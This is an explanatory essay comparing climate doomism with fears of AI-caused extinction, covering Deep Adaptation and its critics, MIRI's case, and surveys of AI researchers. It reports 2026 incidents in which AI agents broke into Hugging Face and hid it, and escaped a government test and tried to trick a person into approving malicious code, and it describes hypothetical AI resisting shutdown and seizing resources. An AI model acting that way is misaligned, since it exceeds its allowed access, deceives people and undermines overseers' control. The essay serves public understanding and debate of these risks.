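# Climate Doomism and AI Doom: How the Two Compare

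## Who expects catastrophe from climate change and from AI

Climate doomism is the view that it is too late to prevent catastrophic climate change or the collapse of society. AI doom is the outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. "Doomer" is an informal, often hostile name for people who think that outcome likely. Climate doomism developed among a few academics from outside climate science and the activists who read their work. The fear of AI doom began in online debates and a handful of nonprofit institutes, and several of the most honoured AI researchers later came to share it.

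Collapse and extinction are different predictions. A society collapses when it quickly loses the institutions that supply food, order, health and shelter, though many of its people may survive. Extinction means that everyone dies. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends. Writers on AI often blur these distinctions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both alarmed researchers and their critics used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

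### Near-term extinction, Deep Adaptation and Extinction Rebellion

Guy McPherson, a retired professor of evolutionary and resource ecology at the University of Arizona, made the starkest climate prediction. "I predict that there will be no humans on Earth by 2026," he said in the interview *On Imminent Human Extinction* (McPherson and Kanth, 2018). He based this on the projected rise in temperature and the loss of species on which people depend. He argued that self-reinforcing feedbacks, such as the melting of Arctic sea ice, would drive warming out of control. According to Truthout's *Are Humans Going Extinct?*, his list of these feedbacks grew from 24 to 40 in less than a year. McPherson lectured on them around the world for six years and built a large readership for his blog, Nature Bats Last.

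Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria in England, argued that a near-term collapse of society was inevitable but that extinction was only possible. He released his paper, *Deep Adaptation: A Map for Navigating Climate Tragedy*, in July 2018, after reviewers for a management journal had turned it down. One reviewer worried about presenting a future scenario "as inevitable reality" and about the helplessness this might cause. Bendell replied to the editor that such worries enable denial, and that he found the requested revisions "either impossible or inappropriate". *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* (McIntosh, 2020) puts the paper's downloads at half a million within the first year.

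Extinction Rebellion, a direct-action movement, launched in London in October 2018, and Bendell contributed to its handbook. Its members at first presented themselves as witnesses to the loss of plants and animals, but soon began to talk about human deaths. Roger Hallam, a co-founder, wrote in a 2019 manifesto that six to seven billion people would die within a generation or two, citing a scientific paper. McIntosh checked the paper and found that it makes no such claim. Hallam had extrapolated the figure from a world 5°C warmer. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, said he knew of no good peer-reviewed model or analysis that gave such a death toll a substantial probability.

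Scientists who had spent years answering people who deny climate change began arguing against people who overstate its dangers. Michael Mann, whom deniers often attacked for his "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, began using "doomism" as a criticism. He called doomism that goes beyond the science "extremely destructive", partly because opponents of climate policy had learned to exploit it.

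In such disputes, people usually turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel completed its latest full assessment, the Sixth Assessment Report, in 2023. The report describes losses that are already irreversible, risks that grow with every increment of warming, and a "rapidly closing window of opportunity" to secure a liveable future for all. It does not forecast human extinction. It also gives no probability of a global collapse of society, but this does not mean the panel ruled collapse out, since it assesses published research and there is little on that subject. The report concludes that deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions would discernibly slow warming within about two decades. That counts against the belief that action is pointless, though it does not settle whether particular societies will collapse.

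### Why some researchers expect to lose control of AI

The central institution on the AI side is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years he decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Nate Soares is MIRI's president.

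Their argument starts from how engineers make these systems. Nobody writes the behaviour of a large language model line by line. Engineers set up billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a training algorithm adjusts them against trillions of words until the outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Companies also want systems that finish long tasks, and to do that a system has to keep steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, which is all "having a goal" means here. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but answers every move with one that serves the win. Training rewards the right behaviour, whatever goal lies behind it. *The Problem* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up craving sweet and fatty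 food, which was once linked to survival but now often isn't. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up steering towards something that matched helpfulness only during training.

MIRI's researchers then consider what such a system would do once it was more capable than people. It could achieve almost any goal more easily if it stayed switched on, kept that goal unchanged and controlled more computers and money, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, an attempt to shut it down or retrain it would therefore be an obstacle, even if it had no malice. A system able to do AI research could also improve its own successors, and the lead over human ability might grow quickly. Developers fix today's models by letting them fail and trying again, but if a system that could overpower humanity failed, there might be nobody left to try again. The researchers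 conclude that extinction is the default result if governments do not halt the work.

Each step has its critics. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test it and change it, as AI companies can with their systems. He adds that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security, automated monitoring and rival AI systems might all stop a takeover, and visible accidents might lead to regulation before one happens. His strongest objection is to the assumption of a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities rise gradually, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safer, and the "first try" problem shrinks. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on the first dangerous one, but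 Kraus finds that they never make clear why the break should be so sharp.

Other critics want to know exactly how everyone would die. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece makes "the whole thing" collapse. Soares considers the specific method irrelevant, because a superintelligence would find methods that people cannot foresee. His reply is consistent, but it makes the claim very hard to check. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to such claims for that reason, saying, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

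### How AI doom reached the public

For two decades, the argument over whether AI would cause a catastrophe was among specialists. In 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in a post dated April Fools' Day, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares set out the full case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, and they call for an international treaty to stop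 such work.

The audience for AI doom grew much larger in 2026. That summer a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. In a separate case, Anthropic's agents got out of a British government test and tried to trick a person into approving malicious code. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, these events gave some of the doomers' theories new weight. Although the agents acted outside their limits, neither case shows a system that could take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

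On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote in a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), adding that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. By the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's posts had drawn over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for his colleagues.

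### Four positions, and who holds them

"Doomer" and "denier" are too coarse to classify all these people. A scale of four positions works better if it keeps the third and fourth separate, because a person who expects disaster on the present course may still think that a drastic change would avert it.

| Position | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal: the catastrophe is not a serious prospect | Peter Taylor (in 2009), Nigel Lawson | David Sacks, Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Philip Ball |
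| Concern: the danger is grave, but catastrophe is not the expected outcome | Michael Mann, Katharine Hayhoe, Gavin Schmidt | Helen Toner, Stuart Russell, Evan Hubinger |
| High alarm: catastrophe is coming unless people change course drastically | Roger Hallam | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Jacob Coxon |
| Too late: nothing can now prevent it | Jem Bendell (in 2018, of collapse), Guy McPherson (of extinction) | No clear case |

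Some of the placements need justification. Taylor, an English ecologist, forecast in 2009 that the world was about to cool, and a decade later he wrote cheerfully to McIntosh about record warmth. Lawson founded the Global Warming Policy Foundation, Britain's best-known climate-sceptic lobby group.

People who dismiss AI doom have much less in common with one another. Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wants lighter regulation and thinks the doomers have been proved wrong. Gebru, a researcher on the harms of existing AI, wants more regulation and thinks talk of extinction diverts attention from those harms. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry itself for the doom story. LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts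 the premise that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the argument requires only that each model is plainly more intelligent than the last and that one will at some point surpass humans.

Hinton has given estimates above and below 50%, so he straddles concern and high alarm. The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill. Yudkowsky would belong there for calling survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post, except that he went on to campaign for a treaty. When Soares said "We've run out of time" in *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), he meant time for technical safeguards. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. On this view control is hopeless, but people could still choose not to build a superintelligence.

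Few people in the lower half of the table chose their label. Mann rejects the label "alarmist" for scientists like himself, saying that the message is alarming but good scientists are not alarmists. BBC News profiled Bendell and his most ardent followers as "climate doomers". On the AI side, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article based on interviews with 20 people including Hinton, Bengio and Toner, reports that many in the group prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. Russell objects to the word's implication that his case depends on the danger being close; it "isn't about imminence", he says. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with evidence and reason), argues that the label turns "given the evidence I have, I believe X" into a fact about who somebody is, and that people find it harder to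 revise an identity than a belief. Those who keep using the word reply that "AI safety" now covers people with quite different aims, and that the doomers have never agreed on another name.

### Size, age, social base and standing

Neither group keeps membership records, so its size can only be estimated from indirect evidence. For climate, the evidence is Bendell's half a million downloads and a Facebook support group for people who expect near-term extinction, which had over 5,000 members according to a reader's comment on Bendell's website. For AI, it is the number of views of Coxon's posts, which is better evidence of curiosity than of belief. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) says the audience laughed when he asked at a 2026 book talk why campaigners against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each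 other. He concludes that few people outside a small community take the doomers very seriously. This is one man's impression, but Axios likewise reports that Americans were becoming more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres well before they heard about extinction.

The two groups differ more clearly in who belongs to them. Bendell's followers meet in workshops, on residencies in Bali and at a yearly retreat in a Greek yoga centre, and the people who wrote to him in 2018 included a computer science teacher in Bangkok and a permaculture organizer from Detroit. AI doomers come largely from two overlapping circles, the Rationalists, who gather online to study clear reasoning, and the effective altruists. Many work in the AI industry themselves. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that their warnings inspired the founding of OpenAI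 and other leading laboratories by convincing people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful.

The evidence on age is limited to scattered cases, which don't establish an average. Coxon is 27, Yudkowsky is in his forties and Hinton is in his late seventies. McPherson had retired before his 2018 interview, the Bangkok teacher was 51, and a Swedish climate modeller told McIntosh about teenagers who were distraught at what they had heard.

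The two groups differ most in how experts regard them. Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, said Bendell's paper contained valid points but was "not based on anything real", and the Oxford geoscientist Myles Allen compared its science to that of the anti-vaccine campaign. But Will Steffen, a retired climate scientist, thought Bendell might be ahead of the game. McPherson is criticized even by environmentalists. Resilience's podcast *How to Lose Friends and Demoralize People* (2023) calls him an "extinction enthusiast" who undermines legitimate concerns.

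AI researchers are themselves divided over the risk of catastrophe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments made on a popular technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. A podcast's guest list is not a survey of the field, but the arguments show where experts disagree. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what present systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. An expert's standing is weaker evidence here than in climate science, because Schmidt and Allen can check Bendell's claims against measurements of the atmosphere, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

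## Inevitable, likely or avoidable: what each doom claim says

A person who predicts catastrophe may be making any of three claims. An inevitability claim is that the catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. A conditional claim is that it will come unless people take a specific action, such as cutting emissions or halting work on superintelligence. A likelihood claim is that it will probably come, because people probably won't take that action. Only the inevitability claim is fatalistic. Someone who makes the likelihood claim is pessimistic about people but may still think the action would work.

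Listeners can easily mistake a likelihood claim for an inevitability claim. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 95% to 10%, and governments have a 10% chance of signing it. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 95% plus 0.1 × 10%, or 86.5%. A fatalist might also say 86.5% but believe the treaty wouldn't change it. Someone who hears only the figure can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the treaty would help. A long record of failure makes the confusion worse. After decades of rising emissions, speakers and listeners alike easily slip from "we won't stop this" to "we can't stop this".

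### Bendell's argument, premise by premise

Jem Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* made an inevitability claim and gave its reasons in enough detail for readers to check them. Two years later, three members of Extinction Rebellion, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), did so in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?* describes the three as a doctoral student in plasma physics, a researcher at a climate and development laboratory, and a recent graduate who had worked on plant ecology. Neither they nor Bendell were climate scientists, but several climate scientists checked the critique's claims.

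Bendell began by arguing that the IPCC works slowly and has a record of underestimating the pace of change, so he gave more weight to measurements made since 2014 and to the judgement of individual scientists. Nicholas and colleagues accept that the panel has sometimes been slightly too cautious. But observed warming has stayed well within the range its models projected, and a review of models going back to 1970 found no systematic error in either direction. Short runs of recent data are a poor substitute for the panel's assessments, since people once concluded from such data that global warming had stopped.

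His next premise was that the climate had begun to change in a non-linear way. He took this to mean that impacts would arrive much faster than in straight-line projections, and that they no longer tracked human emissions. He called this "runaway climate change". His critics reply that "non-linear" only means "out of proportion to the cause", and that many non-linear processes slow down or stop. People stop growing taller, for example, but somebody who knew no biology and watched a newborn grow might expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall.

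Two feedbacks were supposedly driving the runaway change. The first was the loss of Arctic sea ice, which reflects sunlight that dark water absorbs. Bendell relied on Peter Wadhams, a polar scientist who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming that human carbon dioxide had caused. Bendell wrote that this alone made the IPCC's calculations "redundant". Nicholas and colleagues put the global effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C, roughly half of which has already happened. The Arctic would have to be ice-free all year to produce an effect as large as Wadhams expected.

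The second feedback was methane, a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, which lies frozen under the Arctic seabed. Bendell cited a 2010 study that warned of a release large enough to heat the atmosphere by more than 5°C within a few years. He acknowledged that a 2017 review had found no evidence that such a release was near, but suggested that the reviewers might have missed the signs because the Arctic Ocean lacked sensors. He also pointed to readings on the website Arctic News "consistent with" methane rising from the sea. His critics note that Arctic News had once predicted 20°C of global warming by 2040 by fitting a curve to some Arctic temperatures. They add that permafrost and seabed deposits emit 2 to 10 million tons of methane a year, against about 100 million from fossil fuels, which people can choose to stop burning.

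Bendell also argued from the carbon budget, the amount of carbon people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. In 2013 about 270 billion tonnes remained for 2°C, enough for more than two decades at the 11 billion tonnes the world was emitting each year. But economies change slowly and emissions had risen by 2% in 2017, so he thought the world was unlikely to stay within the limit. Nicholas and colleagues don't contest this, and call national pledges "grossly inadequate" even for 2°C. But even if the world is likely to pass 2°C, it doesn't follow that collapse is inevitable. To support the stronger claim, Bendell cited an estimate that the carbon dioxide already in the air would bring more than 5°C of warming, which would mean that no budget was left.

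The last step, from a changed climate to a collapsed society, is the weakest. Bendell listed falling harvests, dying reefs and people driven from their homes, and concluded that "starvation, destruction, migration, disease and war" were on the way. His critics object that he never defined collapse or explained how it would happen. Bendell also reported, as Guy McPherson's opinion, a scenario in which failing societies abandon their nuclear power stations and the meltdowns kill everyone. The critics calculate that humanity would survive even if all 450 reactors released as much radiation as Chernobyl, but this objection applies to McPherson's view rather than Bendell's.

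Together, the objections refute the claim that societal collapse is inevitable. They do much less to refute the claim that it is likely, because showing that the reasons for a forecast are bad does not show that the probability is low. Nicholas and colleagues themselves call some form of societal collapse "plausible" if governments do not take enormous measures. Bendell also wrote in his conclusion that "the point of no return can't be fully known until after the event", which is hard to reconcile with his thesis because it would mean that nobody in 2018 could know the world had passed that point.

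### Bendell's reply and the 2020 edition

Bendell replied in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, accusing his critics of 26 misrepresentations. He said he had never claimed that large amounts of methane were already escaping from the Arctic seabed. That is true, but he had hinted at it, and his case for runaway warming relied on the hint. His denial that he opposed cutting emissions was better supported, because the original paper calls such work "more critical than ever". He still thought collapse unavoidable, but in public he defended the milder view that it is "debatable but plausible". His critics had already granted that collapse was plausible if governments failed to act.

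He also released a second edition, thirteen days after the critique appeared. The main changes of wording all go the same way:

| Subject | 2018 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| What readers face | "an inevitable near-term social collapse" | "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" |
| Starting point of the programme | "social collapse is now inevitable" | "societal collapse is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
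| Coming climate change | "disruptive and uncontrollable" | "disruptive and probably uncontrollable" |
| Wadhams's estimate for Arctic ice | "renders the calculations of the IPCC redundant" | "if correct, it would render the calculations of the IPCC redundant" |

Bendell also dropped the Arctic News readings and stated that the paper "does not prove the inevitability" of collapse. But he kept the phrase "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". He now called this a personal conclusion, drawn from an overview of social and political factors that he had not yet published, so readers could not check it. In places he went further than before, adding that it would be "credible not extreme" to think runaway change had definitely begun.

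The new edition also defines collapse, which the earlier one did not, as "an uneven ending of our normal modes of sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure ...". This is so broad that it is easy to defend the claim that collapse is "already unfolding", since some people are always losing their normal security or sense of meaning. The definition also covers much milder situations than the one both editions describe, in which the reader's taps have run dry and the reader fears "being violently killed before starving to death".

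Climate researchers have disagreed about whether collapse is inevitable. Erik Buitenhuis of the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research told VICE in 2019 that, like Bendell, he thought it was, but that it would probably take decades to centuries. He expected gradual deterioration rather than a disaster within ten years. Michael Mann told BBC News in 2020 that there was no credible evidence of an inevitable near-term collapse, and that Bendell's framing would lead to the same inaction as denial. The two men contradict each other on "inevitable" but not obviously on "near-term", and a collapse that takes two centuries leaves a lot of time to change its course. Neither of them studies how societies break down, which is the weakest step in Bendell's argument.

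### The "if" in the AI claim

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. They don't treat extinction as inevitable, because people could decide not to build it or could first learn to build it very differently. They have little faith in the second option, at least at the present pace, so they ask for an international halt.

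A conditional claim is not fatalistic, but it can still be extreme or wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that death follows if the condition is met. Critics such as Kraus, who doubts that there is a sharp break between safe and deadly systems, dispute that it does.

Yudkowsky's statements from 2022 are harder to classify. They claim that doom is almost certain rather than inevitable, though most readers could understandably miss the difference. In the "death with dignity" post he called survival "unattainable", but his reason was a forecast about human effort, that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". In *AGI Ruin*, an essay he published two months later, he wrote that nothing he described was impossible in principle. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence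 in six months.

A claim that it is "too late" should specify what it is too late for. When Soares said in 2025 that time had run out, he meant for technical safeguards, which still left a political halt as an option. With climate change, it may be too late to save most coral reefs but premature to say the same about civilization.

Bendell's claim was partly about physics, because if the feedbacks had already taken over, people could not have reversed them by changing their minds. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so for now a claim that AI doom is inevitable has to be a claim about people, namely that someone will build one no matter what anyone else does. Competition between companies and countries makes that a serious worry, but governments can change the incentives, unlike the properties of methane.

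### Does "too late" make itself true?

In April 2019 Jeremy Lent, who writes about the history of ideas, published an essay accusing Deep Adaptation of becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He agreed with most of Bendell's diagnosis and thought that even a global carbon price would fall far short. But he argued that people who prepare for doom stop working for political and economic change, which makes doom more likely. He recalled the British War Cabinet of May 1940, which came close to negotiating with Hitler because defeat seemed certain. He added that an unstable system is easier to transform than a secure one, so the current crisis might be an opportunity for change.

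Bendell replied paragraph by paragraph, in a post that Resilience republished. He mainly objected that Lent was judging a belief by its effects rather than by whether it was true. He also disputed the effects, saying that his students had become more radical after considering collapse and that others had left their jobs to become full-time activists. Lent had written that Deep Adaptation's followers "throw their hands up in despair", but Bendell said he had seen nobody do so, and that many of them thought collapse likely rather than inevitable. He distrusted the comparison with war, too, because leaders who promise to do "whatever it takes" may use the emergency to claim unaccountable power.

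Lent's second essay explained how believing in collapse could make it more likely. According to *Collapse or Transformation*, published on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, he described society as two connected systems: a tangible one of farms, machines and buildings, and a cognitive one of myths, values and worldviews. Each system changes the other, so a culture that expects collapse will build less of what could prevent it.

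Lent is right only if human effort can still prevent collapse and belief in collapse weakens that effort enough to matter. Bendell denies the first condition. If warming is out of human control, despair cannot cause the collapse, so the charge that his claim is self-fulfilling cannot refute him without separate evidence about the climate. But if Bendell is wrong, the belief that nothing can help might keep people from preventing collapse.

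The evidence on the second condition is thin. Nicholas and colleagues cite a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change unstoppable were less likely to act on it or to support climate policies. The belief may discourage action, or people who already do little may find the belief comforting, and only an experiment can separate the two explanations. Bendell's students had chosen his courses and met the idea in a supportive group, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a stranger reading the paper alone would respond. Half a million downloads are also few compared with the billions of people whose governments set energy policy, although those readers probably include an unusually large share of the activists Lent was counting on.

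In his reply, Bendell also told Lent that people who call collapse "likely" are finding solace in the thought that it might not happen, and that "inevitable" was "closer to my felt reality". That may be good advice about facing fear, but his feeling that the word fits is not evidence that collapse is inevitable.

With AI, a belief in inevitability could become self-fulfilling by prompting action rather than despair. A company convinced that its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does has a reason to build it first, and each company that reasons this way makes the others' belief more likely to be true.

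### The idle argument

In *On Fate*, Cicero gives a general argument for doing nothing, which ancient philosophers called the idle argument. The argument is that you are fated either to recover from an illness or not to, and whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The modern version replaces recovery with the survival of civilization and the doctor with a climate law or an AI treaty.

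The mistake is in the words "whether or not". If you will recover, it may be because you will call the doctor, and you would not recover otherwise. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that some events are fated together: if Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. To decide what to do, you need to know what would happen if you acted differently, and you can't infer that from a fact about what will happen.

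Bendell's argument is better than this because he offered physical grounds for thinking that the outcome no longer depends on what people do, rather than reasoning from the bare fact that the future will be one way or the other. If those grounds were sound, he could say that collapse will come whether or not people act, but he could not say the same about everything else. As he told Lent, a mass movement that failed to stop collapse might save people from starving and secure nuclear stations before the power failed. His critics overlook this when they write that civil disobedience would make "no sense" against governments that were about to fall, since people might reasonably march to demand food stores.

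A reader of the U.S. Intellectual History Blog reversed the idle argument. He asked whether we aren't always better off assuming there is a chance, since nobody knows the odds and believing in the end does nothing to prevent it. That works only if acting on hope doesn't use up the resources needed to prepare for the worst, as it would if a town spent its whole budget on preventing a flood and had no money left for boats.

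### Whether partial success is possible

Most effects of climate change get worse with each increment of warming. The IPCC's 2018 special report projected that 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. So even if the world misses the 1.5°C target, preventing each further tenth of a degree is still worthwhile. Nicholas and colleagues make a similar point about societal collapse, which they argue is "not a binary" because it comes in different kinds and degrees.

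Writers commonly treat extinction as all or nothing, since either some people survive or none do. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats prevention the same way. If half the world's countries cut their emissions, the planet warms less, but if half ban superintelligence and another country builds it, the book argues that everyone still dies.

The contrast is too neat, because probability comes in degrees even when the outcome does not. Lowering the chance of extinction from 90% to 89% would save, on average, 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, and is worth as much as lowering it from 10% to 9%. Extinction can also come sooner or later, and a partial ban that delayed a fatal system by ten years would give everyone ten more years of life and researchers ten more years to find a way to prevent extinction.

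AI could also do terrible harm without killing everyone, for example through a failed takeover or a war fought with systems that nobody fully controls. If AI's abilities rise gradually, as Kraus thinks possible, people may survive such harm and learn from it, much as they do from floods and heatwaves.

Climate harm does not increase smoothly everywhere. Some parts of the climate system may have tipping points, past which their own feedbacks drive further change. Harm that looks gradual for the planet can also be total for the people it reaches first. An island nation can lose its whole territory to the sea even when the rise in the global average is modest.

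## Where the probabilities come from

Cutting the chance of extinction from 90% to 89% matters a great deal, but only if the 90% comes from a sound method. Climate scientists and AI researchers estimate probabilities in very different ways, so a percentage from one field rarely means the same as one from the other.

### What "10%" means for something that can happen only once

An insurer can estimate a house's chance of burning down this year at 1 in 500 by counting fires in similar houses. Nobody can do that for the fall of a global civilization or for an AI takeover, because neither has ever happened. One alternative is to calculate the probability from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers do this when they project an asteroid's path thousands of times from slightly different starting measurements and count the projections that end in a collision. The other alternative is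 to state a degree of belief. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in this sense considers it as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and it is nearly always a degree of belief. People can test such beliefs across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, that is good evidence that her percentages are reliable. A single event is a much weaker test. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the outcome favours the second by only 1.11 to 1, and if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Anyone judging a p(doom) therefore has to look at the forecaster's record on other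 questions and the reasons for the figure.

### How climate scientists arrive at "very likely"

Climate scientists can calculate much more of their answer. A central quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In the 2021 volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated it from the physics of clouds, water vapour and ice, from the warming recorded by thermometers since the nineteenth century, and from past climates such as the last ice age. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. An error about the ice age would not affect the thermometer readings, so agreement between the methods is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Some of the newest climate models had simulated faster warming than was observed, and the IPCC used observations to correct for that.

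In the panel's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, so "medium confidence" does not mean 50%. The probabilities also depend on judgement. In its 2013 report, the panel labelled the range that covered 90% of the model results for late-century warming only "likely", because the models might all be missing something.

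These projections also assume a particular path for emissions. If emissions stay near current levels until the middle of the century and then fall, the best estimate is 2.7°C of warming by the century's last two decades, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. The authors give no probability that emissions will follow that path, because that depends on what governments decide.

The step from warming to collapse has no comparable support. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction "dangerously underexplored", but gave no probability of collapse. It cited an analysis of the wording of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more got less attention than its likelihood warranted. The paper suggested that this was because international targets had drawn research towards 1.5 and 2°C, scientists tend to err on the side of caution,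 and chains of famine, disease and war are hard to model. It warned that by 2070 two billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today, and called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that researchers had also overstated the danger by relying heavily on emission scenarios that now look implausibly high. Both complaints can be right, because a reader could find many studies of crop yields in a world 5°C warmer but very few of whether governments would survive the resulting famine.

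### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of what AI researchers expect. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which researchers gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. The median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was 5%.

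The figure newspapers usually quote comes from a later question, about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline, and it covers futures in which everyone survives under the permanent control of machines. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the spread of the 1,321 answers from AI researchers in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the 5% median reflects little consensus.

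AI Impacts published its newest survey round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The change is smaller than the doubled median suggests. The mean rose by only about two points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them become more worried. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

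A bigger worry is who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients answered. The 51% comes to roughly 760 people, or under 4% of the addresses. Those who didn't reply may think much the same, but people who worry about AI might also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that it asked everyone who finished the survey about such outcomes in two ways, using four precise wordings in all, and that the medians were 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one loaded question produced the result, but it doesn't address the views of people who never replied. Portfolio notes that the sample also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI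 companies, because those companies now publish less.

An extreme case shows how much selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked people who had chosen to attend an adapted version of the same question. Their median answer before the event started was around 50%.

The surveys also show that people can give a worrying probability to an outcome without it being their main concern. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents in the newest round thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at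 least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

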